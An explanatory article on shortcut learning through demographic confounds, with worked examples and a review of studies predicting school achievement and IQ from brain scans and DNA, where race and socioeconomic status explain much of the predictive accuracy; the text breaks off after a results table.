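# Shortcut learning through demographic confounds in predictive models

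## How a model can score well by recognising a group

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a predictive model scores well on its test data by relying on a feature that happens to go with the right answer, while its builders believe it detects something else. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The paper compares the fault to the behaviour of rats in an experiment, which seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the walls apart once the experimenters controlled for smell.

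When the data describe people, the shortcut is often demographic. Race, neighbourhood, parents' education, age and sex correlate with test scores and diagnoses, and leave traces in brain scans, X-rays, voice recordings, DNA and text. A model can therefore predict a disease or an ability partly or wholly by recognising which group a person belongs to.

The target is what a model's builders want it to predict, such as an exam result or a diagnosis. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the available data but is not the signal the builders believe the model detects. Shortcuts usually arise from a confounder, a variable associated with both the model's inputs and the target that creates or inflates the association between them. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of head movement. Brain scans reflect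 age, but people of different ages also move differently in the scanner, and movement alters the image. A brain-scan measure of ageing might therefore be "nothing more than expensive measurements of head motion".

A mediator is a variable on the causal path from one thing to another. If parents' income pays for better schooling and schooling raises exam results, then schooling is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the real effect of income. The arithmetic is the same whether we adjust for a confounder or a mediator, so telling them apart requires knowing what causes what.

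A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for an attribute, as a postcode does for income. Deleting an attribute from the data seldom removes the information, because proxies for it remain. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from the way researchers collect a sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference with photographs of birds. Waterbirds really do appear on water more often than landbirds, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of the collection. Similarly, a disease may really become more common with age, but a study that compares elderly patients with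 young healthy volunteers adds a correlation between age and disease through its choice of participants. Both kinds of correlation make shortcuts possible, and collecting more data in the same way does not remove either.

### How studies record race, ancestry and socioeconomic status

US researchers often record race using the categories that the federal Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for government data. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* requires at least seven: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. It describes them as socio-political constructs, not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The revision was the first since 1997, and OMB (2026) has postponed the deadline for agencies to submit their action plans to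 March 2027, so the older categories are likely to persist in health and education data for some time. In some datasets people report their own category, while in others an observer assigns it or a statistical method estimates it.

Genetic ancestry is measured separately from race. Geneticists estimate it by comparing variants in a person's DNA with those of reference samples, and the result is a matter of degree. In *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, tell researchers not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation or as a basis for assigning ancestry labels.

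Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's or neighbourhood's economic and social position. Researchers measure it by income, parental education or an area index. An area index gives every household in a neighbourhood the same score, whether rich or poor.

A correlation between race and an outcome does not show a biological cause. According to the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), race and ethnicity correlate with things that influence health, such as socioeconomic status and discrimination, but do not themselves cause differences in health. Even sickle cell trait, which Americans have stereotyped as a Black condition, follows the geography of malaria and occurs in people of various racial groups. So if a model's predictions depend on race, that finding alone does not show whether the inputs carried traces of income, housing, skin colour, medical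 care or something else.

Testing for any of this requires a record of the attribute, which is becoming less certain in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), which argues against removing race and ethnicity questions, reports that they are starting to disappear from federal data collections and that a draft Commerce Department rule would drop them from the 2030 census.

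### Two groups and one test

Suppose 200 people sit a test. In group A, 70 of 100 people pass, and in group B, 30 of 100 pass. A model receives each person's brain scan but extracts only the person's group from it. It predicts a pass for everyone in A and a fail for everyone in B. It is right about 70 people in each group, so its accuracy is 70%. The baseline is a null model, which gives everyone the same prediction, usually the average. Half of the 200 people pass, so a null model is right half the time.

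Medical studies more often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, and 0.5 is chance. The 100 passes and 100 fails make 10,000 pairs:

- In 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs the person who passed is in A and the person who failed is in B. The model ranks these correctly.
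- In 30 × 30 = 900 pairs it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the other 4,200 pairs both people belong to the same group, and the model ties them.

The AUC is therefore (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70.

For a target on a scale, such as IQ, studies use other measures. Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values rise and fall together. An out-of-sample correlation uses only people outside the training data. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, in the target's units. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the model's average squared error to the null model's. It equals r² when the predictions have the right scale and average. If the predictions are badly scaled, a model with a positive r can still have a larger average squared error than the null model, which makes its variance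 explained negative.

In the example, if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the model predicts each group's pass rate (0.7 or 0.3), then r is 0.40 and the model explains 16% of the variance. Its root-mean-square error is 0.458, against 0.5 for the null model, which is an improvement of only 8%. The same model has an AUC of 0.70, which might sound respectable in a medical journal.

### Stratifying, subtracting and matching

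Stratified analysis means training or testing a model separately within groups that share the same value of the suspected confounder. Within group A, and likewise within group B, the model gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. Accuracy stays at 70% in each group, but this is not evidence of skill, since a null model for group A alone would also predict that everyone passes and be right 70% of the time. Accuracy by group therefore needs to be reported with the baseline for each group.

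Subtracting group means is the simplest case of confound regression, which removes from the target or the inputs the part that a regression on the confounder predicts. The average outcome is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. After the subtraction a pass in A counts as 0.3 and a fail as −0.7, while in B a pass counts as 0.7 and a fail as −0.3. Outcomes in both groups now average zero, and the model's correlation with them drops from 0.40 to 0. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the version for inputs:

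X_clean = X − zŵ

Here X stands for the inputs, z for the confounder and ŵ for the weights from a regression of X on z. The weights are estimated on the training data alone and then applied to the test data. Estimating them on both sets together makes the two sets dependent on each other and can bias the result.

Matched evaluation tests the model on cases and controls paired so that the confounder no longer predicts the target. Matching keeps all 30 fails and 30 of the 70 passes from group A, and all 30 passes and 30 of the 70 fails from group B, so half of each group now passes. The model is right about 60 of the remaining 120 people, and its AUC is 0.50. The drawback is that matching discards 80 people.

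These tests would be of little use if every model failed them. A second model might pick up a weak signal of how well people prepared, flagging 60% of those who pass and 40% of those who fail in both groups. On the full data, it would look worse than the model that recognises only the group.

| | All 200 people | Inside each group | Group means subtracted | Matched 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
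| Model that recognises the group | AUC 0.70, r = 0.40 | AUC 0.50 | r = 0 | AUC 0.50 |
| Model that detects preparation | AUC 0.60, r = 0.20 | AUC 0.60 | r = 0.18 | AUC 0.60 |

Results on real data can resemble the second row. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) matched eyes into 79 pairs, each with one glaucomatous eye and one healthy eye, from people at most two years apart in age. In these pairs, age and sex alone predicted the diagnosis no better than chance, but classifiers built on three image models still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

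Chyzhyk and colleagues also describe a simpler check to run before any of the three, which is to predict the target from the confounder alone and compare the result with the model's. In the example, the group label alone gives 70% accuracy, so the scan has added nothing. All of these checks can mislead, for instance by removing real signal or leaving part of the confounder in place.

### The product rule

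A short formula gives the correlation to expect from a model that works only through the group. Let f be the prediction, Y the target and A an attribute with two values. If f carries information about Y only through A, so that f and Y are unrelated inside each group, then

corr(f, Y) = corr(f, A) × corr(A, Y)

The derivation starts from the covariance of f and Y. It splits into two parts, the average covariance inside the groups and the covariance between the group averages. The first part is zero by assumption. For the second, code A as 0 or 1. A straight line passes through any two points, so the average of f in each group is exactly a + bA, with b = cov(f, A) / var(A). Likewise the average of Y is c + dA, with d = cov(A, Y) / var(A). The covariance of the two lines is b × d × var(A), which gives

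cov(f, Y) = cov(f, A) × cov(A, Y) / var(A)

Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of f and Y gives the rule. The rule still holds for an attribute with many values, such as income, if the average of either f or Y changes linearly with the attribute.

In the example, corr(f, A) is 1 and corr(A, Y) is 0.40, so the product is 0.40, as observed. A model whose predictions correlated with the group at 0.8 would reach 0.32. Because no correlation exceeds 1, a model that works only through A can never correlate with the target more strongly than A does. If a model exceeds this limit by more than sampling error, it has picked up information besides A, though that information may be another confounder.

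The comparison is still informative when a model scores below the ceiling. The flags of the model that detects preparation have a correlation of only 0.08 with the group. If that model worked only by recognising the group, its correlation would be about 0.03 (0.08 × 0.40), but it is actually 0.20.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the problem

Model builders normally hold back part of their data and test the model on it. This test can detect overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of the training sample. It cannot detect a group shortcut, because both parts of the data come from the same population, in which group and outcome are linked. The group model's expected accuracy on another 200 people from that population is again 70%.

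Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small neural network and pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke the link between position and shape. A rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original pictures, so scores on pictures of that kind cannot distinguish them.

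Ordinary training does not steer a model away from the shortcut, because it rewards low error however the model achieves it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to take the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. This plausibly describes a brain scan in which sex or age is easy to detect but the features underlying a test score are faint.

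A change in the link between group and outcome exposes the shortcut. The group model's accuracy falls to 50% in a population where half of each group passes, and to 30% where the pass rates are reversed. Testing on data from another city or hospital will therefore reveal the shortcut only if the link is different there. In a second city with the same gap between the groups, the model would score 70% again.

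### Unequal accuracy and badly chosen targets

People often use the word "bias" to cover both shortcuts and two other faults. One is unequal accuracy, where a model or device errs more often for some groups than for others. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are a well-known case. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* cites a University of Michigan study in which the devices missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. This happens because oximeters read less accurately through darker skin, without identifying the patient's race.

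Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, found the same separation in a model that classifies skin conditions. It was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients, and acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, which makes an age shortcut the obvious suspect. The researchers retrained the model many times while strengthening or weakening the age information in its internal features. The disparity did not change systematically, and they concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the cause. (A model can encode an attribute without using it.)

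Conversely, the group model in the worked example is 70% accurate in both A and B, so comparing accuracies would show no difference between the groups. But its errors are lopsided, because it predicts a fail for all 30 people in B who pass and a pass for all 30 people in A who fail.

The other fault is a target label that does not measure what the model's users care about. Amazon's hiring tool learned from earlier human decisions, so its target was which applicants recruiters had favoured, and these may not be the ones who would have done the job well. Suppose also that the examiners in the worked example marked group B's papers too harshly. A model that predicted every result correctly would have an AUC of 1 inside each group and on the matched sample, but it would reproduce the harsh marking in full. Stratifying, subtracting and matching cannot reveal this fault because they all use the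 recorded result as the correct answer. Finding it requires a second measurement of the outcome, for example by examiners who re-mark the papers without knowing the group.

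## School achievement predicted from brain scans and DNA

Several research teams have used brain scans to predict young people's scores on school achievement tests. Their models have explained about 10% of the variance in scores, or reached a correlation of about 0.3 with them. Orlichenko, Daly and colleagues (2023) concluded in *ImageNomer* that these models were probably detecting participants' race. Orlichenko had led one of the earlier prediction studies himself. In *A Demographic-Conditioned Variational Autoencoder for fMRI Distribution Sampling and Removal of Confounds*, Orlichenko, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictive accuracy remained after removing race, age and sex from the data.

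Both papers use the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, a dataset of brain scans, DNA and test results from healthy people aged 8 to 23. The analyses focus on two groups, European and African, which the researchers call both races and ancestries, so the results cannot separate race from genetic ancestry.

### The scans, the DNA and the test

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where brain cells are active. The researchers took this signal over time from 264 small regions of the brain and calculated the correlation between every pair of regions. These correlations are the person's functional connectivity, and they turn each scan into a list of 264 × 263 / 2 = 34,716 numbers. Participants had three scans, one at rest, one during a working-memory task and one while they identified emotions.

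The DNA data consisted of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. The first paper used 10,433 of them and the second 35,621.

The models predicted each person's score on the Wide Range Achievement Test (WRAT), a standard test of school skills. The researchers adjusted the scores for age but not for race. In the second paper's sample, the 619 people of European ancestry averaged 108.7 and the 535 of African ancestry averaged 95.7, with a standard deviation of about 14.8 in each group. In 2023 Orlichenko and colleagues rejected the idea that race causes achievement, citing a study that found that the quality of people's education predicts their scores on the test's word-reading section.

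The prediction models were ridge regressions, a form of linear regression that shrinks its weights to limit overfitting. The team trained each model on 80% of the people, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

### Race alone predicts better than the scans

In 2024 Orlichenko and colleagues compared predictions of school achievement from brain scans and DNA with those of a model that received only a person's race. The table below converts the paper's errors to variance explained, which for the race-only model is 1 − (13.91 / 15.18)² = 0.16.

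| Input to the model | Root-mean-square error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None (null model) | 15.18 | 0% |
| Race alone | 13.91 | 16% |
| Connectivity at rest | 14.73 | 6% |
| Connectivity during the working-memory task | 14.44 | 10% |
| Connectivity during the emotion task | 14.46 | 9% |
| DNA variants | 14.03 | 15% |
| Connectivity features decorrelated from race, age and sex | 15.18 to 15.20 | about 0% |
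| DNA features decorrelated in the same way | 15.14 | under 1% |

Race, recorded as one of two values, predicted the scores better than 34,716 brain measurements did. DNA did about as well as race, since the difference between their errors (0.12) is smaller than the variation between random splits (0.3 to 0.4). The group averages also imply that race accounts for 16% of the variance in scores. A 13-point gap between groups of this size and spread corresponds to a correlation of 0.40 between race and score, and 0.40² is 0.16.

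In their 2023 analysis, Orlichenko and colleagues had already found that brain connections correlated more strongly with race than with the test score, and that in almost all regions the connections linked to the score were a subset of those linked to race. The DNA showed a similar overlap. Six of the 20 variants most strongly correlated with the score were also among the 20 most strongly correlated with race. Two sets of 20 drawn at random from the 10,433 variants would rarely share even one.

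### How much a pure race detector would explain

The following calculation combines figures from both papers but appears in neither. It multiplies two correlations, following the product rule from "How a model can score well by recognising a group".

In the 2023 paper, a classifier identified race from connectivity with 85% accuracy, against a baseline of 55%. For two groups of similar size with similar error rates, 85% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual race. Race correlates with the score at about 0.4. A model that only detected race this well would therefore correlate with the score at about 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and explain about 8% of the variance, which is within the 6 to 10% that connectivity explained.

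The same reasoning applies to the DNA result. DNA identifies these two groups perfectly, according to the 2023 paper, so a model that used DNA only to detect race could explain up to 16%, and the actual DNA model explained 15%.

This check is rough because the two papers use different subsets of the cohort, 830 people in the first and 1,154 in the second. The rule also requires the correlation between race and the predicted test scores, which neither paper reports, and a classifier trained to detect race may detect it better than a regression trained on test scores does. The 2024 paper also reports higher accuracy, 93 to 97%, for classifiers trained on synthetic scans to identify race in real ones, which would raise the expected variance explained to between 12 and 14%. These figures may be inflated because the program that generated the synthetic scans was trained on the same cohort. On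 either estimate, detecting race would be enough to produce the connectivity result, though the calculation cannot prove that the models only detected race.

The link between connectivity and race also appears outside the Philadelphia data, though the signal evidently carries over only partly between studies. The team tested its race classifier on a second dataset, which includes people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, their relatives and healthy volunteers. It correctly identified 76% of the African American participants and 64% of the White ones. The overall accuracy was 68%, about what labelling everyone White would achieve, since two thirds of the sample were White. But averaging the two groups' accuracies gives 70%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A classifier trained on the second dataset and tested on the Philadelphia data did worse, correctly identifying 90% of the European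 group but only 38% of the African group.

### Predicting scores within each group

If the models work by recognising race, they should fail among people of the same race. In 2023 Orlichenko and colleagues trained and tested separate models within each racial group, and then within groups defined by the mother's level of education. The table shows the root-mean-square errors.

| Participants | Null model | Connectivity | DNA |
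|---|---|---|---|
| African ancestry | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| European ancestry | 14.0 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Mother had 12 years of education or fewer | 15.0 | 14.1 | not reported |
| Mother had 14 years of education or more | 15.3 | 15.0 | not reported |

Within each racial group, connectivity predicted achievement no better than the null model. DNA did slightly better, but not significantly so. The paper concluded that if connectivity or DNA affects achievement in healthy children at all, the average effect is very small.

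For DNA, that conclusion may be too strong. Judging by its prediction errors, DNA explained 7% and 6% of the variance within the two groups, almost half of the 14% it explained in the whole 2023 sample. These figures might be noise, but the lack of statistical significance in a few hundred people does not show that they are. Geneticists have better tools for dealing with confounding by ancestry, which they call population stratification. The section "Polygenic scores for education" describes these tools.

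Small samples also make the connectivity result harder to interpret. The race analysis covered 407 people of European and 326 of African ancestry, so splitting by race left roughly 260 to 330 people to train each model's 34,716 weights. Some of the lost accuracy might come from having less data. Even with perfect weights, a weak signal would be hard to confirm, because a correlation measured in 326 people has a standard error of about 0.055, and a true correlation of 0.1 could easily be statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper does not report a control that trains on random mixed-race groups of the same size, which would test whether the prediction still works with less data.

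One figure from 2023 does not fit the race explanation. Across the whole sample, the best connectivity model had an error of 13.6 against a null of 15.1, so it explained 19% of the variance. That is more than the 10 to 15% stated in the paper's abstract, and more than race alone could explain. Taken at face value, it would mean connectivity carried information besides race. But the larger 2024 sample gave much weaker results, and the 2023 figure is hard to reconcile with the failure within each group. It may reflect a favourable choice of model.

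When participants were split by mother's education, connectivity explained about 12% of the variance among those whose mothers had no college education, which the paper calls barely significant, and about 4% among the others, which was not significant. The paper concludes that socioeconomic status is also a confounder, but a less serious one than race in this cohort.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because each education group still contained people of both races, so a model could continue to use race as a shortcut. Mother's education is also a rough measure of socioeconomic status, and the cohort data don't include family income. Dividing people by race lowers the null error from 15.1 to about 14, because it removes the gap between the group averages, but dividing them by mother's education hardly changes it. Dividing people into broad groups using a rough measure can leave most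 of the confounding in place. Race may then look like the stronger confounder partly because it stands in for income, school quality and other unmeasured factors. The study in the next section, "Children's IQ predicted from brain scans", has much fuller records of family and neighbourhood circumstances.

### Removing race from the features

The method in the 2024 paper keeps everyone in one sample. It starts from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first network, the encoder, compresses each person's connectivity into a shorter list of numbers called latent features. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original connectivity from that list. In the team's version, DemoVAE, the decoder also receives the person's age, sex and race, so the latent features no longer need to contain them. A penalty during training discourages the encoder from storing them anyway:

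L = (1 / (N_z N_y)) Σ_j Σ_k ρ(z_j, y_k)²

Here z_j is one of the N_z latent features, y_k is one of the N_y demographic variables, and ρ is the correlation between them across participants. The penalty is the average squared correlation between features and demographics, so it is zero only when every correlation is zero.

Ridge regressions on the resulting features predicted the test scores no better than the null model. Before the correction, connectivity correlated significantly with more than half of 169 questionnaire, cognitive and task measures in the cohort. Afterwards, only four correlations remained at the 1% significance level. Race may not explain all of the lost correlations, because the participants ranged from children to young adults and DemoVAE also removed the effects of age. But age cannot explain the result for achievement, since the team had already adjusted those scores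 for it.

Decorrelation can also remove real signal. Suppose that good schooling alters brain connectivity and raises test scores, and that one group has had less access to it. Connectivity would then carry traces of schooling that correlate with race, and the penalty would remove the part of the signal that does. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) provides some evidence for such a pathway. It found that education and substance use substantially mediated the association between race or ethnicity and connectivity.

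In the two-group example of the previous section, the model that detected preparation kept most of its correlation with the outcome after group means were subtracted. If connectivity held a comparable signal about achievement among people of the same race, some of it should have survived DemoVAE too, unless the compression lost it. An autoencoder keeps what helps to rebuild the scan, and a faint trace of reading ability might not help much. An ordinary autoencoder without the demographic penalty did retain correlations with more than half of the 169 measures, so compression alone does not erase everything. But the paper does not report how well that autoencoder's features predict achievement, and that comparison is needed to tell whether the signal was lost in compression or was absent from the scans.

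The method leaves some clinical signal intact. When Orlichenko and colleagues used it to remove age, sex, race and even diagnosis from the data of 405 people in the schizophrenia dataset, the remaining features still correlated with antipsychotic use and with four symptom severity scores. The loss of the achievement signal is therefore informative. Connectivity also failed to predict achievement within each racial group. Together, these results suggest that any signal independent of race was too faint for these models to find in a sample of this size.

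### Larger errors for Black participants

A shortcut through race affects people unequally. If one person of European ancestry and one of African ancestry in the Philadelphia cohort both score 102, a model that predicts group averages would predict 108.7 for the first and 95.7 for the second. It would overestimate the first person's score by about seven points and underestimate the second's by about six.

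In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) compared the errors of connectivity models for Black and White Americans. They used data from 948 adults in the Human Connectome Project and 5,351 children aged 9 to 11 in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. They trained models on participants of all races and tested them on pairs of one Black and one White participant who were similar in age, sex, head movement and score on the measure being predicted. Accuracy was the variance explained, relative to the variance of the scores in the training data. Because this baseline was the same for both groups, lower accuracy always meant larger errors.

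In the adult dataset, accuracy was significantly lower for Black participants on 42 of 51 measures and significantly higher on none. The models could barely predict most of these measures for anyone, but five of the six they predicted reasonably well showed the same gap. In the children's dataset, accuracy was lower for Black children on 20 of 36 measures and higher on five, including a test of abstract reasoning.

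Among the children, the models tended to underestimate the cognitive scores of Black participants relative to White ones, and to overestimate their social problems, rule-breaking and aggression. Li and colleagues point out that a diagnostic tool with such errors could produce more false positives among Black children. A model that used race as a shortcut would also underestimate a Black child's cognitive score relative to that of a White child with the same true score. The researchers had removed the effects of parental education, age, sex, head movement and head size from the children's data, but not those of race. However, a race shortcut alone would produce errors of similar size in both groups, as in the example of the two people who score 102, so it cannot by itself explain why the errors were larger for Black participants.

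One possible reason is the make-up of the training data, since White participants made up 76% of the adult sample and 56% of the children. To test this, Li and colleagues trained new models on equal numbers of children from different groups:

- Models trained only on White children were more accurate for White children on 25 measures and for Black children on one.
- With half of the training children from each group, the counts were 22 and five.
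- Models trained only on Black children were still more accurate for White children on 18 measures, and for Black children on eight.

Changing the training data therefore narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap may come from earlier steps. Software aligns each scan to a standard brain template, and researchers built the common templates mostly from people of European descent. Sarah Genon, who led the study, said in The Transmitter's *Biases skew behavioral predictions from brain scans* that the field had optimised its processing methods for mostly White populations. Li added that researchers had also validated the behavioural tests mostly in White populations, so the scores may not mean the same thing in every group.

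The choice of accuracy measure also affects the comparison. For some behavioural measures, such as aggression in the adult dataset, the correlation between predicted and true scores was higher for Black participants even though their errors were larger. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so a model can rank people well and still predict scores that are too high or too low for a whole group. A group whose true scores vary more will also tend to have larger errors. *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models* (2026) examines this second possibility by comparing the variances of brain and behaviour measures in 3,892 White and 844 Black participants in the ABCD Study.

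In the adult dataset, Li and colleagues could not find good matches for 28 of the 129 Black participants. These 28 were more often women and tended to have less education and lower incomes. The matched comparison therefore leaves out some of the people a model trained on a mostly White sample might work worst for.

### People who defy the stereotype

*Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) started from the models' errors on individual people instead of from racial groups. The researchers trained models to classify people as high or low scorers on cognitive tests from their brain connectivity. They recruited 129 people at Yale for the main dataset and repeated the analysis on 163 people from a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and 664 from the Human Connectome Project.

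In the Yale data, the models beat chance on 14 of 16 tests. The researchers then retrained each model 100 times on different subsets and counted how often it misclassified each person. The models classified most people correctly on nearly every run and a smaller group wrongly on nearly every run. If the errors were random, the models would have misclassified most people about half the time. The models tended to misclassify the same people whichever scan they were trained on, and models for similar tests misclassified similar sets of people.

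The models tended to misclassify high scorers with little education and low scorers with a lot of it. Years of education correlated with the frequency of misclassification at −0.33 among high scorers and 0.32 among low scorers. Age, head movement and race showed similar reversals. The models received no information about race, but they often labelled high-scoring participants of colour as low scorers and low-scoring White participants as high scorers. Greene and colleagues concluded that the models had learned stereotypical profiles of high and low scorers and failed for people who did not fit them. The group model in the previous section fails in the same way.

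The researchers also reversed the models, so that connections that had counted towards a high score now counted against it. A reversed model trained on correctly classified people in one dataset classified the misclassified people in another with 64% accuracy (Yale and UCLA) or 76% accuracy (Yale and the Human Connectome Project). This is to be expected if the two datasets yield similar models, because both models will misclassify mostly the same people, and reversing a model that is usually wrong makes it usually right. The links with education and race are more informative because the method does not guarantee them.

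Unlike the Philadelphia studies, this one found signal beyond the demographics. Connectivity was still associated with test scores in most cases after the researchers controlled for all the recorded covariates, including education, race, age and head movement. Such an adjustment can only remove the effects of variables that researchers have measured. Greene and colleagues describe the models as predicting a mixture of cognition and circumstances. They also warn that standard corrections assume a covariate relates to the outcome in the same way for everyone, and that when this is false, a correction can fail or even create a new confound.

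### Correcting the errors

Later studies have looked for ways to reduce these errors. *When Brain Models Aren't Universal* (2025) compared 81 types of MRI measurement in the ABCD Study. Training on equal numbers of White and African American children reduced the accuracy gap between the groups without lowering overall accuracy, and adding more African American children beyond that point brought progressively smaller gains. The gap was largest for measures of brain structure and smaller for measures of brain activity during tasks. Combining several types of scan improved prediction but did not make it fairer.

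*Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction* (2026) addresses the case where researchers have very few Black participants. It takes a model trained on White children and adapts it with data from 10 to 100 African American children. The most successful method gives those children more weight during training. Errors for African American children fell most when the model used measures of brain structure, but hardly at all when it used functional connectivity.

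The journal eLife published this study with critical reviews. One reviewer objected that the paper did not report the gap between the groups after adaptation, so it showed better predictions for Black children but not a smaller disparity. The same reviewer found it troubling that ten children could change the results, and suggested that the method might merely shift the predictions up or down without learning anything about the brain. The adapted models might also have found a new shortcut. Black participants are unevenly distributed across the ABCD Study's sites and scanners, so a model could use traces of the scanner as a proxy for race. Testing on sites not used in training would help rule this out.

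Correcting for race alone would not be enough, because other characteristics also go with larger errors. In *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined errors on more than 100 behavioural measures in three cohorts. Head movement, head shape and sex were consistently related to errors on multiple measures. In the two cohorts of young people, predictions of mental health and of social and emotional traits were especially vulnerable.

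Models that estimate age raise the same concern. *Derivation of machine learning brain aging biomarkers* (2026) used 40,414 connectivity scans to build a measure of accelerated brain ageing, found that ethnicity could bias it, and investigated eleven ways to remove the bias.

However, controls for race and socioeconomic status have not become routine. *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers* (2026) predicts cognitive ability in the ABCD Study from connectivity. It controls for age, sex and the individual scanner to keep demographic artefacts out of its models, but its listed controls do not include race, parental education or income. Any of these could still account for part of the models' accuracy.

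## Children's IQ predicted from brain scans

Models can predict children's IQ scores from brain scans with moderate accuracy. Among about 4,600 American nine- and ten-year-olds, one type of model's predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.36. But *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek et al., 2026, Science) found that the scans reflect a child's socioeconomic status (SES) more strongly than IQ, and that models trained to predict IQ rely heavily on SES.

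The Philadelphia researchers had only the mother's education as a measure of SES. This team used the ABCD Study, which also records each family's income and neighbourhood, the child's sleep and screen time, and hundreds of other variables. They could therefore remove SES from the predictions, train models only on children from rich or poor neighbourhoods, and check whether a model trained on IQ had learned to predict SES. Some of them have concluded that the scans show nothing about IQ itself, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

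### 649 variables and a neighbourhood index

The team measured functional connectivity between 333 regions of the cortex, which gives 333 × 332 / 2 = 55,278 connections per child, and cortical thickness at 59,412 points. It kept only children with at least five minutes of scanning free of head movement, which left 2,316 in a discovery sample and 2,263 in a replication sample. The two samples came from a split of the whole cohort that balanced site, age, sex, ethnicity, family income and parental education.

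The IQ measure is the total score on the NIH Toolbox Cognition Battery, a set of short cognitive tests. The SES measure is the social and economic part of the Child Opportunity Index, which rates neighbourhoods, not households. It correlates with IQ at 0.31, while family income and parental education each correlate at 0.34.

The researchers first correlated each of 649 variables with every connection. SES had the strongest single correlation, at 0.24. Sleep duration reached 0.19, screen time 0.17 and IQ 0.16, which put IQ in 59th place. Of the 40 variables most strongly related to connectivity, 37 were socioeconomic. The list contains many overlapping measures of the same neighbourhoods, which makes that count less meaningful but does not affect the comparison of 0.24 with 0.16. The ranking was similar in the replication sample, in a larger group of 7,620 that included children who moved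 more, and in scans taken two years later.

Models that combined many connections predicted SES better, with an out-of-sample correlation of 0.40. In an interview for *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage* (Mesa, 2026), Beatriz Luna, a developmental neuroscientist at the University of Pittsburgh who was not involved in the study, called this "mind-boggling."

The model predicts SES from the brain, and it explains 16% of the variance in SES (0.40² = 0.16). Mesa and the university's press release both reverse this, describing 16% as the share of the differences in children's brain function that SES accounts for, and the paper's discussion uses similar words. SES explains at most 6% of the variance in any single connection (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

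### The brain regions involved

The connections that correlated with SES were mostly in regions that handle movement and the senses. The map for IQ was similar (the two maps had a correlation of 0.72). The IQ map did not resemble the frontal and parietal activity that other studies have recorded while people solve reasoning problems.

Marek and colleagues treat this mismatch as a sign that SES confounds the link between brain and IQ. The mismatch is only suggestive evidence, because the regions most active when people solve puzzles need not be the ones whose resting connectivity differs between high and low scorers.

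Removing SES from the IQ map reduced its similarity to the pattern produced by stimulant drugs, which act on alertness, from 0.42 to −0.08. Its similarity to the reasoning map rose from −0.04 to 0.16, which was barely significant. If this similarity is real, some of the signal left after the adjustment is related to thinking.

### Removing SES from the predictions

To test the prediction models, the researchers randomly split the 4,579 children in half 100 times. In the training half, they condensed the connections into 34 components, which together captured 20% of the variation between children, and fitted a ridge regression that predicted IQ. In the test half, they regressed each component on SES, subtracted the part that SES predicted, and gave the remainder to the trained model. They did the same for models of SES, subtracting the part that IQ predicted. The table shows the out-of-sample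 correlations.

| Input and test | Predicting IQ | Predicting SES |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, no adjustment | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Connectivity, the other variable subtracted | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Connectivity, test samples where IQ and SES are uncorrelated | 0.24 | 0.30 |
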